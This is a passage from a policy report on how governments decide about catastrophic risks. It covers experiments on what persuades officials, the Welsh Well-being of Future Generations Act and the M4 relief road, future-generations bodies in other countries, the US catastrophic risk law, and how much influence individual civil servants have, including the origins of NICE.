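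The newest experiment suggests that presentation can also mislead officials. For *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), 1,713 American city and county employees chose between invented programmes described in a table in November 2025. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Political support rather than opposition added 8.9 points, and fitting existing processes added 5.4. Evidence from a randomised trial rather than a focus group added only 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also rated the research behind large effects as more rigorous when it was no better.

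Large effects also gained more than 10 points of support when the researchers wrote them as percentage changes. A fall in evictions from 6 per cent to 5 per cent of tenants can be written as a fall of one percentage point or of 17 per cent, and the second sounds much better.

Spohn and colleagues emailed almost 228,000 people and only 0.7 per cent responded, so the participants may be unusually interested in research. Their results seem to conflict with earlier ones from American cities, where the size of the effect made much less difference. The most likely reason is that employees filling in a survey do not have to find anyone to run the programme. They may sincerely prefer the programme that works best and still let it lapse.

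### Why published results promise too much

Officials who trust large effects are especially easy to mislead if the published effects are too large. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, with trials of nudges published in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

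DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Suppose a nudge adds 1.4 points, but a trial is so small that only a result above 6 points is statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate of a benefit will be more than four times the true effect, even if every researcher reports honestly. Most of the remaining gap comes from the two groups testing different kinds of nudge. The government trials were already very large, so little of the gap comes from nudges becoming less effective when more people receive them.

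Officials can guard against overstated effects by giving more weight to large trials and to collections that include failures, such as the nudge units' records. This evidence covers only nudges, so it doesn't justify dividing every published effect by six. But a much smaller error can change a decision. The hypothetical mask stockpile, with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5, would no longer be worth its cost if masks saved about 35 per cent fewer lives than the studies predict.

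### From reminder letters to catastrophes

None of these experiments concerned a catastrophic risk. A city learns within three months whether a new letter makes people pay their fines, but a government may wait thirty years to learn whether its pandemic plan works, and even then it will have no comparison group. In the meantime its officials rely on models, exercises and expert estimates, and the experiments did not test how officials respond to those. The policies in the experiments were also easier to adopt. A mayor can order a reminder letter alone, while a £500 million stockpile needs the agreement of the Treasury and several departments, so one good briefing is likely to have less effect on the decision to build the stockpile.

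Inertia could matter less for catastrophic risks, because leaders take more interest in them. A mayor has no reason to think about the wording of a letter, so staff follow the usual routine. But a prime minister worried about a pandemic can create and fund a new team. South Korea expanded its laboratory network after its MERS outbreak, a change that would not have happened under existing routines.

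Britain's experience before 2020 suggests the opposite. Ministers were worried about a pandemic, and officials knew about most of the gaps, just as the American city staff knew their trial results. But the ministers' interest lasted for one meeting, too short to create a routine. If cities drop a successful letter that costs almost nothing to send, a programme that needs warehouses, contracts and yearly exercises should be even easier to drop.

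Routines also preserve mistakes. The health department kept its 2011 influenza strategy for years after it needed revision. A city that sends a bad letter can see the unpaid fines, but a department with a bad pandemic plan gets no comparable feedback. Inertia is therefore probably a bigger problem for catastrophic risks than for letters, and making a practice routine helps only if someone has to review it.

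Officials' trouble with large numbers probably affects decisions about catastrophic risk as well. Officials who would pay only ten times as much for 1,000 times the benefit will undervalue protection against the worst disasters more than protection against ordinary ones. Side-by-side comparisons might correct some of this, but the experiment used benefits that officials could take as certain. A small chance of preventing millions of deaths is harder to judge, and nobody in these studies had to judge one.

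Governments can test parts of their preparations more often than they face disasters. They could run trials of how to get doctors to report unusual infections sooner, or retired nurses to answer an emergency call. These trials would measure steps towards survival, not survival itself. Toma and Bell found that officials discounted programmes far too little when the evidence concerned only such a step, even when told how rarely it led to the final goal. A department could therefore mistake a good response rate in a drill for proof that it was ready.

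The evidence from the American cities also suggests how to design the mask stockpile. Hospitals buy masks every week. If the health service held several months' extra supply and used the oldest masks first, the reserve would rely on a purchasing routine that already has staff, a budget and suppliers, and fewer masks would expire. A separate emergency warehouse would need its own manager and people to defend its budget in every spending round. A standby vaccine factory could not be added to an everyday purchasing routine, so ministers would have to create a routine for it and keep paying for it in years without an outbreak.

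## Do laws and offices meant to protect the future change decisions?

Writing a programme into law is one way to keep it going after ministers lose interest. Some governments have passed laws to protect future generations, by creating an office to speak for them or by requiring public bodies to consider them. The United States has a narrower law that requires officials to assess the worst dangers and plan for them.

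### The case for representing future people

About 360,000 people will be born in Wales in the next 20 years, according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*. None of them can vote on the roads and debts they will inherit, so politicians risk little by harming them. Giving someone the job of objecting to such harm is meant to increase that risk.

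The philosophers John and MacAskill list the main proposals in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). They blame governments' neglect of the future on ignorance, short electoral cycles, and people's preference for themselves and those they know. They suggest four reforms because no single one would address all these causes.

Some proposals would set up research institutes inside government that choose their own subjects and publish reports. Legislators might have to respond to these reports. The US Congress had a similar office, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies from 1972 until Congress closed it in 1995. In a 1990 study, 91 per cent of congressional staff rated its reports as useful or very useful.

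John and MacAskill also propose a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and paid well for about two years, to advise on behalf of future generations. Its members would not need to win elections or please donors. John and MacAskill point to Ireland, where a citizens' assembly led to the referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion. The Irish case is good evidence that randomly chosen citizens can handle a divisive question, but weaker evidence that they would put people born in 2150 ahead of themselves. No government has tried a futures assembly.

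Under their third proposal, legislators would have to publish a "posterity impact assessment" of any bill with significant long-term effects, much as developers have to assess environmental damage. The penalty for a harmful bill could be embarrassment or something stronger, such as an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. Lord Bird introduced a bill in the House of Lords that would have made British public bodies assess effects at least 25 years ahead, but it did not become law.

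The most radical idea is a second chamber of parliament devoted to future generations, with members chosen by lot. The state would set their pensions decades later, according to how well they had met long-term targets. John and MacAskill call this speculative and would start with the milder reforms, which they think later governments are less likely to repeal.

The argument that future people need protection because they cannot vote is strongest for slow damage that arrives after today's voters have died. A pandemic next year would kill current voters, and Britain neglected that danger anyway. For pandemics or nuclear war, an office for the future would be useful mainly because someone in it would always have a reason to raise the subject.

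### What the Welsh Act requires

Wales has gone furthest. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government, to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, and to take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The goals include a more prosperous, a healthier and a more equal Wales. Public bodies must also follow five "ways of working": think long term, prevent problems, join up their goals, collaborate, and involve the public.

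The Act also created the Future Generations Commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint after consulting the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The commissioner advises public bodies and can formally review any of them under section 20, requiring the body to hand over information and then publishing recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow these unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to, or decides on an alternative. It must publish a response either way, with reasons if it refuses.

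The commissioner can compel an answer, but cannot stop a project, fine anyone or overturn a decision. Derek Walker, commissioner since 2023, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the review was "not a strong power, but it is the strongest power that I have" (*Fit for the Future?*, 2026). Jane Hutt, the minister responsible at the time, told the committee that the government had deliberately given people no enforceable rights under the Act because it wanted to encourage better decisions. Several public bodies agreed, fearing that tougher enforcement would replace cooperation with box-ticking.

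Several witnesses said that nobody has successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Caer Smyth of Cardiff University thinks that some of its duties could support a court case, but those duties concern procedure. A judge could ask whether a council had considered the long term, which is much easier for the council to prove than that it made a good decision.

The commissioner's office has about £1.6 million a year to influence a public sector that spends nearly £30 billion. Reviews are expensive, and a change in accounting rules stopped the office from saving up for them. By March 2026 there had been only two, both under the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, though she said the threat of one had sometimes been enough. Walker began a review of the move to renewable energy in November 2026.

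### The road that Wales did not build

Supporters of the Act often cite the M4 relief road. The Welsh Government had proposed about 14 miles of six-lane motorway to relieve congestion around Newport. The road would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. BBC News (2019) put the cost at £1.4 billion.

A public inquiry into the M4 relief road sat for 83 days from February 2017. In *Summary Proof of Evidence of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales*, Howe (2017) argued that the road was not in the interests of future generations, that the government had not properly followed the five ways of working, and that it could spend £1 billion better. The government, which was bound by the same Act, disagreed. Its closing submission called her suggestion that the plans conflicted with the Act "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road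 criticism*). The inspector recommended building the road.

Mark Drakeford, who had become first minister in December 2018, rejected the road on 4 June 2019. His decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* (2019), gives two reasons, either of which he considered sufficient. His cabinet had concluded in April that the road was unaffordable, so he could not justify forcing people to sell their land for it. He also gave more weight than the inspector had to the permanent damage to the Levels. His only conclusion about the Act, in one short paragraph near the end, was that refusing the road would not breach it.

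On this evidence, the Act allowed Wales to refuse the road but did not require it to. Ministers had defended the road under the same law for two years before the first minister and the budget changed. Howe welcomed the decision, and Walker still says that the Act helped to protect the habitats (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). They may be partly right. Drakeford wrote the letter to withstand a legal challenge, so it is a poor guide to everything that influenced him, and the Act had given the road's opponents an official witness whom the government had to answer in public. But Ken Skates, a former transport minister who now leads Welsh Labour, told the Senedd that the cost had been prohibitive (Groves, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*).

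He said so while arguing for a new relief road. In October 2026 the Senedd voted 46 to 44 for work to begin on one. Labour, which had cancelled the previous scheme, proposed the motion. The Plaid Cymru government, in office since May, has ruled out the old route but will spend 18 months studying other road schemes. Mansfield reports in *Campaigners condemn Labour’s U-turn over M4 relief road* that a relief road could now cost about £3 billion and that the planning system no longer protects the old route from other development. The cost and the loss of that protection are probably bigger obstacles to a motorway across the Levels than the Act is.

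### What auditors and reviewers found

The Auditor General for Wales, Adrian Crompton, must examine how public bodies apply the Act. Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) reported that most had built their well-being objectives into their main strategies. Others had objectives that seemed unconnected to their daily work, and some had not looked at theirs for some time. Crompton's staff checked four new regional bodies in 2023, and only two had published objectives by the legal deadline. He found that the Act was changing conversations and some decisions but "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Much remained to be done on budgets, staffing and buildings.

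The Senedd committee also found mixed results in March 2026. Many of the most positive witnesses worked for bodies that the Act covers, so they had some reason to describe their compliance favourably. Climate Cymru, a campaign group, said the result was often a tick-box exercise. Few of the nearly 350 citizens who took part knew much about the Act, though they liked its aims once someone explained them.

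Some of the outcomes the Act is supposed to improve have worsened. Healthy life expectancy has fallen for four reporting periods in a row, to 58.5 years for women and 59.2 for men, according to Nation.Cymru's *Commissioner warns that your postcode could cost you 19 years* (2026). Audit Wales reported that the number of children in care rose by 28 per cent between 2015 and 2024. These figures do not show that the Act failed, because Covid-19 and inflation hit Wales in the same decade and nobody knows how Wales would have fared without the Act. Comparing Wales with similar parts of England might help to estimate the Act's effect. The last Welsh Government did some early work on an evaluation but left the decision to its successor.

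The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' earlier *Section 20 Review* of the Welsh Government may explain the uneven results. It found that the Act's success owed more to leadership and commitment than to embedded process. As with the letters in American cities, an existing routine seems to matter most. Reorganising a body's budgeting around the Act gives it such a routine, but writing a separate statement of objectives does not.

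The Senedd committee wants the present government to review the Act by June 2027. It also recommended that the Senedd take over appointing and funding the commissioner, who currently depends on the government he is supposed to criticise, and that ministers consider letting him take public bodies to court.

### Finland, Israel and Hungary

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament from different parties. Once in each parliamentary term the government presents a report on the future, and the committee responds. It also picks its own subjects, often new technologies, and seldom handles bills. It has lasted partly because its members are elected, so their colleagues cannot complain that outsiders are interfering. Members can also learn about long-term problems there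 and use the knowledge later in office. Jyrki Katainen chaired the committee before he became prime minister. The committee's effect on particular decisions is hard to trace. Finland had a national reserve of masks in 2020, but it came from a separate supply agency with its own fund, supported by a levy on energy.

Israel's commission had more power. The Israeli parliament created it in 2001 under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, who could demand information from ministries and comment on bills. He could delay legislation because he was entitled to time to prepare his comments. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later repealed the law that established the commission.

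Hungary's parliament elected an environmental lawyer, Sándor Fülöp, as its ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He investigated citizens' complaints, could intervene in court cases and could call on polluters to stop. In 2012, under a new constitution, the government merged the separate ombudsmen into one office, and the ombudsman for future generations became a deputy with less freedom to act alone.

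John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with vetoes or similar powers are too partisan to survive a change of government. Two academics gave the Senedd committee the same explanation for Israel, and it fits well there, since legislators had an obvious reason to get rid of someone who could hold up their bills. The explanation is less clear for Hungary, where the reorganisation also abolished the separate ombudsmen for data protection and minorities, so the government may have wanted fewer independent critics of any kind. Weak bodies can be closed too. The Office of Technology Assessment could only write reports, and Congress closed it to save money.

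### Duties to assess catastrophic risk

None of these bodies was set up mainly to deal with catastrophes. The US Congress addressed them directly in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The law defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. It orders the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess such risks within a year and every ten years after that. The assessments must cover pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies. FEMA must then add a strategy for protecting civilians to the federal emergency plans and test it in an exercise.

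RAND carried out the assessment for the two agencies. Willis and colleagues published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. They judged that the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes was steady or falling, while human activity could raise the risk from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI over the next decade. They stressed how uncertain these judgements were, especially for AI.

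FEMA's strategy was due in the spring of 2025, about six months after the assessment. By then President Trump had suggested abolishing the agency and set up a council to review it, and it lost nearly a tenth of its staff in the first five months of the year. There is little public evidence that FEMA has written the strategy or held the exercise. Officials can contract out a study, but a strategy needs several departments to agree on who will pay. Congress also set no penalty for missing the deadlines, so an agency with other emergencies can neglect them, much as British officials neglected the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. The law did produce an official list of dangers that any later administration can use, which is more than most countries have.

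International commitments are looser still. In September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, promising to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The declaration is not legally binding, and governments will review progress in 2028. The UN has also proposed a special envoy for future generations. *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* (Price, 2026) credits that idea to the Welsh example.

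The European Commission published a preparedness strategy in March 2025 that promised a single assessment of threats across the EU by the end of 2026. Britain published an analysis of slow-building "chronic" risks that July. Both are policies, so a later government or Commission can drop them without repealing a law. In February 2026 the Senedd passed an environmental law that creates an independent watchdog to hold public authorities to account, according to the Welsh Government's *Wales strengthens environmental protections as landmark Bill passes Senedd*. The law also requires ministers to set binding targets for wildlife. So when Wales wanted enforcement, it chose a separate body with a narrower subject.

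### Are these bodies symbolic, undemocratic or distracted?

Critics of the Welsh Act say it "lacks teeth", and a symbolic law can do harm if it lets ministers look responsible without changing anything. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, called this "future-generations washing". Defenders reply that changing how officials think takes longer than ten years, and Hutt described the effort as a 20-year programme. They may be right, but supporters could say the same after any disappointing decade, so the argument would be more persuasive if the government named in advance the results it expected by 2035. The better defence is that the office is cheap. Improving one £30 million decision a year by a tenth would cover its cost, though the Auditor General thinks measuring its value for money would be difficult, if not impossible.

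Giving such an office more power strengthens another objection, that nobody elected the commissioner and people not yet born cannot say whether he represents them correctly. Future people might prefer the road and the jobs to the wetland. Democracies already let unelected judges and central bankers overrule politicians, but outsiders can check whether a central bank meets its inflation target, and there is no comparable test of what people in 2100 want. The case for representing future people is most convincing where their wishes are hardly in doubt, as with surviving a pandemic, and weakest on transport policy. Voters who think the government is neglecting them may also resent an office for people who don't exist yet.

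Walker's priorities, which include food, culture and the Welsh language, and fair pay, support the complaint that ordinary causes take over. When he turned to AI in November 2026, he asked for a pause on approving new data centres, mainly because of their demands on energy and water, as Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* reports. All of this falls within his job, because the Act defines well-being so broadly that almost any good cause qualifies. Its goal of a "resilient" Wales is mostly about ecosystems and adapting to climate change. The British government controls defence, so a Welsh commissioner could do little about nuclear weapons. But health is a Welsh responsibility, and a commissioner could use a section 20 review to examine whether Wales is ready for the next pandemic.

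A commissioner with a broad remit will tend to follow public concern, because a weak office depends mainly on public support for its protection. A narrower remit prevents this but leaves the body with fewer supporters, as FEMA's unfinished duties suggest. The independent preparedness body that Hallett proposed for Britain would have a narrow remit and a basis in law, but it would still need a budget that ministers could not quietly cut and members of Parliament who read its reports.

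## How much difference can one official make?

Whether a government buys masks or revises an old pandemic plan depends partly on the officials responsible. 80,000 Hours has tried to estimate the value of one official's influence in Britain, and economists have measured the effect of individual officials in a few jobs where results are easy to count. The two kinds of evidence are hard to combine because the economists mostly studied people who buy goods or run offices rather than advise ministers.

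### The budget per official

80,000 Hours divided the government's planned spending for 2017–18, £802 billion, by the number of officials at each of three levels. The highest is the Senior Civil Service, which covers deputy directors and above.

| Level | Officials | Spending per official |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All civil servants | 419,400 | £2 million |
| Graduate scheme level and above | 145,320 | £6 million |
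| Senior Civil Service | 5,100 | £157 million |

It then guessed, from "rough impressions", that a talented official could improve how well budgets are spent by 1 to 10 per cent. For a senior official's £157 million, that would be worth between £1.6 million and £15.7 million a year. 80,000 Hours itself suggested a lower figure, perhaps hundreds of thousands of pounds a year for someone working on a pressing problem. It did not show its calculation, but 1 to 10 per cent of the £6 million in the middle row would give roughly that.

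These numbers are nearly ten years old. The civil service has since grown by about a quarter, and public spending has risen too. But newer figures would not help much, because the main problems are in the method.

Much of the £802 billion was beyond the influence of civil servants. Laws passed years earlier set who gets a state pension or a benefit, and the government has to pay interest on its debts. The total also includes money that councils spend, and council staff are not civil servants. An official who pays pensions can make the service quicker or cut mistakes, but cannot move the money to a better use.

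The table also counts the same money three times. For every senior official there were about 27 others at graduate scheme level or above, working on the same budgets. If the senior official gets credit for the whole £157 million, those 27 cannot also get credit for £6 million each. The table leaves out ministers, special advisers and Members of Parliament, who influence the money too.

### What a successor would have done

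If one candidate turns down a post, somebody else usually takes it and does some of the same good. A person's counterfactual impact is the difference they make compared with what would have happened had someone else held the post:

counterfactual impact = budget × share open to influence × (official's improvement − successor's improvement)

If the official can influence half of the £157 million and makes that spending 1 per cent more effective, the gain is £785,000 a year. If the next candidate would have achieved four-fifths of that, or £628,000, the official's counterfactual impact is £157,000. This is a tenth of what the lower end of 80,000 Hours' range implies, but nearly twice the £81,500 that a typical senior official earned at the time.

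The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions, all of which are invented:

| Share of budget open to influence | Official's improvement | Successor's improvement | Counterfactual impact per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 8% | £1.57 million |
| 50% | 1% | 0.8% | £157,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8% | £31,400 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.2% | −£157,000 |

In the last row, the official does good but the public is still worse off, because the person they beat to the job would have done more good. 80,000 Hours says that officials need to be better than the people who would otherwise have the job. It thinks the work is most valuable when done by people with a clear "edge", such as specialist knowledge, better use of evidence or more attention to the long-term future.

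Nobody knows how good the typical successor is. If many strong people apply and the panel chooses well, the runner-up may be almost as good as the winner, so the difference will be small. If a team can't fill its posts, the job would otherwise stay empty. The formula also ignores what happens to the runner-up, who will probably take another job and do some good there. Including that would raise the estimate, perhaps by a lot if the runner-up joins another government team that is short of people.

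Officials can also do harm. Suppose an official who is right four times out of five adds £785,000 in each good year and loses the same amount in each bad one. The average gain is £471,000, less than the £628,000 the successor would have achieved. 80,000 Hours warns that it is especially easy to make things worse in policy, because policies have unintended effects and it is hard to know what works. The officials who wrote Britain's 2011 influenza strategy were influential, and their assumption that nobody could stop a new virus probably did harm in 2020, though nothing suggests that they were careless or badly motivated.

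Budget per official is a poor measure for catastrophic risks, since the teams that work on prevention spend little. A better measure is how much an official changes the chance of a good decision. The invented mask stockpile had benefits that exceeded its costs by £0.71 billion. An official who raised the chance that ministers bought it by one percentage point would add £7.1 million in expectation. If a successor would have raised it by 0.8 points, £1.4 million of that would be the official's own contribution. 80,000 Hours compares this kind of influence to voting, where one person seldom changes the result but has a large effect when they do. Unlike with votes, nobody can count how often officials change a decision, so the one percentage point is as much a guess as the 1 to 10 per cent.

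### Officials whose results economists can count

Good officials may end up in good offices, which makes it hard to tell whether the official or the office is responsible for good results. Economists deal with this by tracking officials who move between offices. If the prices an office pays fall wherever a certain purchasing officer joins and rise again when she leaves, she is probably the reason.

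Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, did this with 16 million purchases that Russian schools, hospitals, ministries and other public bodies made by electronic auction from 2011 to 2016. They used the wording of the contracts to sort goods into narrow categories, so that they could compare prices for the same item. The average officer bought for about five organisations, and the average organisation used about five officers.

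When a Russian organisation switched from a procurement officer in the worst quarter to one in the best quarter, the prices it paid fell by 18 per cent on average. Raising the worst quarter of officers to the 75th percentile would save 4.6 per cent of Russia's $86 billion annual procurement spending, or about $4 billion a year. Officers who paid low prices also tended to do better on an index of delays, cost overruns and complaints, so they were not simply buying from unreliable suppliers.

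The best-known result is that officers and organisations together account for 39 per cent of the variation in prices, about half each. That figure is a ratio of standard deviations, 0.49 for officers and organisations to 1.28 for prices overall. Economists more often compare variances, the squares of those numbers, which gives a share of about 15 per cent. That is still a large share, given that they were all following the same rules.

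Better officers stood out mainly by attracting more bidders. An officer buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov disqualified one firm because its application did not give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the final price was less than 10 per cent below the maximum. Regional measures of corruption did little to predict which officers paid more.

In *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (2022), Fenizia studied the Italian social security agency, which processes claims for pensions, unemployment pay and disability benefits. An anti-corruption law requires managers of its main offices to move every five years. Using records from 2011 to 2017, Fenizia counted the claims each office processed per worker, giving more weight to claims that should take longer. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised an office's productivity by 10 per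 cent. Managers explained 9 per cent of the variation in productivity, about a third as much as lasting differences between offices.

Most of the gain came from older staff retiring when a productive manager took over. The managers could not hire or fire, but they could reassign work, and they kept up output with fewer people. An index of speed and error rates did not get worse. Fenizia estimated that moving the best managers to the largest and most productive offices would raise the agency's output by at least 6.9 per cent without replacing anybody. If that is right, an official's effect depends partly on which post they hold, even when the job is the same.

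The World Bank's staff are closer to policy officials, since they design projects and negotiate them with governments. Limodio (2021), in *Bureaucrat Allocation in the Public Sector*, linked 3,385 projects in 127 countries to the 715 managers who had prepared them. The Bank rates each finished project from 1 to 6, and the average was 4.2. After allowing for country, sector and year, the standard deviation of the managers' effects was 0.66 points, compared with 0.45 for countries, so on this measure the manager mattered at least as much as the country.

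Part of that 0.66 is luck, because a manager with only three projects can do very well or very badly by chance. Among managers with more than eight projects the figure was 0.44, which is probably nearer the truth. The Bank also partly rates its own work, although a separate evaluation group checks the ratings and higher-rated projects did have higher economic returns. Limodio found that better managers tended to work in countries where projects usually did worse. The Bank may send them there deliberately, or it may reward people who go with promotions.

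Studies of hospital chief executives disagree. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke and colleagues, 2019) found little evidence that individual chief executives changed how English public hospitals performed, even though hospitals paid some of them much more than others. But *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, 2025) found that hospital deaths in Chile fell by 8 per cent after the government introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for chief executives. The new system replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management. English hospitals may have been choosing among candidates who were all reasonably qualified, so replacing one with another would make less difference. Or one person may have less effect on an organisation as large and complicated as an English hospital.

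Government also works less well when good people leave. Italy capped the pay of top public managers in 2014. *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025) found that managers affected by the cap became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and that the most productive were especially likely to go. It estimates that the cap reduced the productivity of public management by about 2 per cent and saved 0.1 per cent of the cost of public employment.

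### Why the studies say little about policy

For officials who buy standard goods such as boots, 80,000 Hours' guess of 1 to 10 per cent looks reasonable beside the Russian results. All these studies needed many similar tasks and an agreed measure of success. Best and colleagues dropped about 5 million purchases of services and public works from their data because no two were alike. The same methods would be hard to apply to a submission on pandemic policy, because it has several authors, the minister may ignore it, and there is no early test of whether it was right.

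A policy official could make less difference than a purchasing officer, because economists, lawyers, the Treasury and ministers all check the work and can correct a bad draft. The official could also make much more difference, because a bad assumption that survives those checks applies to the whole country for years. Limodio's results suggest that who designs a project matters, but a World Bank manager has more control over a project than a British Grade 7 has over a policy.

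The Russian study shows why officials who test a new rule only in the best-run offices could misjudge its effect. For part of each year, the government paid winning bidders 15 per cent less if they supplied certain foreign goods, to help Russian manufacturers. Best and colleagues estimated that this lowered prices by 12 per cent for the least effective quarter of buyers, but by only 0.7 per cent for the most effective quarter. The least effective buyers had been attracting few bidders, and the rule brought in local firms.

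### How NICE began

The main evidence that officials shape policy comes from stories. 80,000 Hours opens its profile with the origin of NICE, the body that tells England's National Health Service which treatments are worth their cost. After Labour won the May 1997 election, Tony Blair made Alan Milburn a health minister and told him that the party had no health policy and he had to get one. Clive Smee, the health department's chief economist, remembered Milburn as "hungry for ideas".

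In *A Terrible Beauty*, Timmins, Rawlins and Appleby (2016) tell what happened next, largely in the participants' own words. Ministers wanted a strategy to improve the quality of care, and the whole department contributed to a huge submission. Graham Winyard, the deputy chief medical officer, doubted that anyone had read it. Two meetings with ministers went badly. The night before the third, Winyard and his wife sat up drawing a plan on transparent sheets, with what government could do on one side and what the medical professions could do on the other. The plan included a national body to produce guidelines on which treatments worked and were worth the money. When he finished and turned off the projector, Milburn told him to leave it on, and ministers discussed the plan for the rest of the meeting. Winyard believed "that was where NICE was born".

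But Winyard also said that the plan mostly pulled together things that were already happening. He had set up a regional committee to evaluate treatments in 1991, and other regions had similar ones. The government had been funding a national programme to assess health technology since 1993. Simon Stevens, the health secretary's special adviser, had helped develop the idea of judging treatments by cost-effectiveness while Labour was in opposition. Around the time of Winyard's presentation, perhaps before it, another minister, Baroness Jay, asked Michael Rawlins whether the committee he chaired on the safety of medicines could also advise on value for money. Rawlins told her to give the job to a separate body, because a committee that had to make both judgements would confuse them. He later became NICE's first chairman.

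Historians credit several people with creating NICE. Atkinson and Sheard (2020), in *Origins and Establishment of NICE*, the transcript of a discussion among people involved, say that Stevens and health officials each designed part of it, and that its first leaders did much of the rest. They found no sign that Stevens had a particular kind of institution in mind. In their history of NICE, Atkinson and Sheard trace it to ideas from the 1970s and 1980s about using evidence in health policy. Raftery (2016), reviewing *A Terrible Beauty*, says that ministers and the department had concluded from several difficult cases that they needed an independent body. One case involved beta interferon, a multiple sclerosis drug that cost about £10,000 per patient per year and that only some parts of the country would pay for.

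Without Winyard's presentation, Britain would therefore probably still have created something like NICE, but perhaps later or in a different form. If it had come a year later, his counterfactual impact would be one year of its benefits plus the value of any lasting difference in its design. The design mattered. The government's first announcement, in December 1997, did not promise that the new body would assess drugs. Officials considered giving that work to another organisation, and Smee wrote a paper for Baroness Jay on the choice before the government gave it all to NICE. Smee's paper is much less famous than Winyard's drawings but may have had as much effect on what NICE became.

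### What the stories prove

The Treasury official who told 80,000 Hours that she had determined how £250 million was spent gave a much shorter account. Hers is one of a small number of interviews. Nobody has published the version of the senior officials, who may already have been leaning the same way. She also told the story as an example of influence, which may not be beneficial, since an official can steer £250 million to a worse use. If she improved the spending by 1 per cent, the gain was £2.5 million, and if a colleague would have achieved four-fifths of that, her own contribution was £500,000. That would still be an excellent return on one official's salary for the year.

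Such stories are good evidence that officials can have influence and of how they get it, but poor evidence of how often it happens. Histories rarely mention officials whose ideas failed, or those who talked a minister out of a bad idea before anybody else heard of it. People also tend to overestimate the importance of meetings they attended. Winyard's account is more believable than most because he played down the originality of his plan and because other participants, some of whom had different preferences, described the same period. 80,000 Hours adds that many of the officials it speaks to feel they have little influence. They may be underestimating it, as it is hard to see, but their view deserves as much weight as the success stories.

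### When an official has more influence

Milburn wanted a policy but did not have one, which is probably the best situation for an official with a plan. It helps if the minister cares enough to act but not enough to manage the details. Officials redesigning grants to local councils told researchers quoted by 80,000 Hours that their only instruction was to make the system "simpler and fairer". Simple formulas are often unfair, so the officials had to decide how to balance simplicity against fairness.

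Officials can also gain influence by working on details. In another case from the same research, officials checking whether a bill gave a public body enough power found a problem that could affect the wording of many other laws. Few ministers would have spotted it or wanted to spend time on it.

A crisis or a change of government can reopen a question that had been closed for years. Atkinson and Sheard, in *A policy window opens*, describe Labour's arrival in government in 1997 as the catalyst for NICE. In March 2020, British ministers needed options for compulsory restrictions within days, and an official who had already worked some out would have received much more attention than in 2018. But urgent decisions get less checking, so an official's mistakes also do more damage.

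These conditions do not necessarily raise counterfactual impact. A minister who urgently needs a plan will take one from somebody, and if five officials have the same idea, it hardly matters which of them presents it. Scarce expertise can raise an official's impact, because a replacement would probably not have it. In a survey quoted by 80,000 Hours, only 31 per cent of policy officials had done similar work in the same area before taking their current post. Knowledge alone may not be enough, since 80,000 Hours also found that specialists such as statisticians tend to supply analysis while generalists decide the main parts of a policy. The specialist has to be present when the options are chosen, or be able to persuade someone who is.

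One more official who knew about coronaviruses might have been useful in the overstretched Cabinet Office unit that compiled Britain's risk assessment before 2020. That official could have written a scenario in which contact tracing failed. The health department might have ignored it, but ministers would have found it harder to believe that an influenza plan covered everything.

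## Which parts of government handle catastrophic risks, and whom do they hire?

The Cabinet Office unit that compiled Britain's risk assessment, where another specialist might have helped before 2020, no longer exists. In 2022 the government split it into the Resilience Directorate, which plans for emergencies, and the COBR Unit, which runs the response when one happens. Other offices that handled catastrophic risks have merged or closed too. In late 2026 the main ones are these:

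| Danger | Britain | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies in general | Cabinet Office | FEMA, National Security Council | Commission's civil protection department |
| Advanced AI | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | AI Office |
| Pandemics | UK Health Security Agency, health department | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, health department | Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority, European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control |
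| Nuclear weapons | Defence and foreign ministries | National Nuclear Security Administration, Pentagon, State Department | Mostly left to member states |

Most people in these offices spend their time on smaller matters, such as floods, food poisoning or the upkeep of existing weapons. For someone who wants to work on catastrophes, the choice of team therefore matters more than the choice of department.

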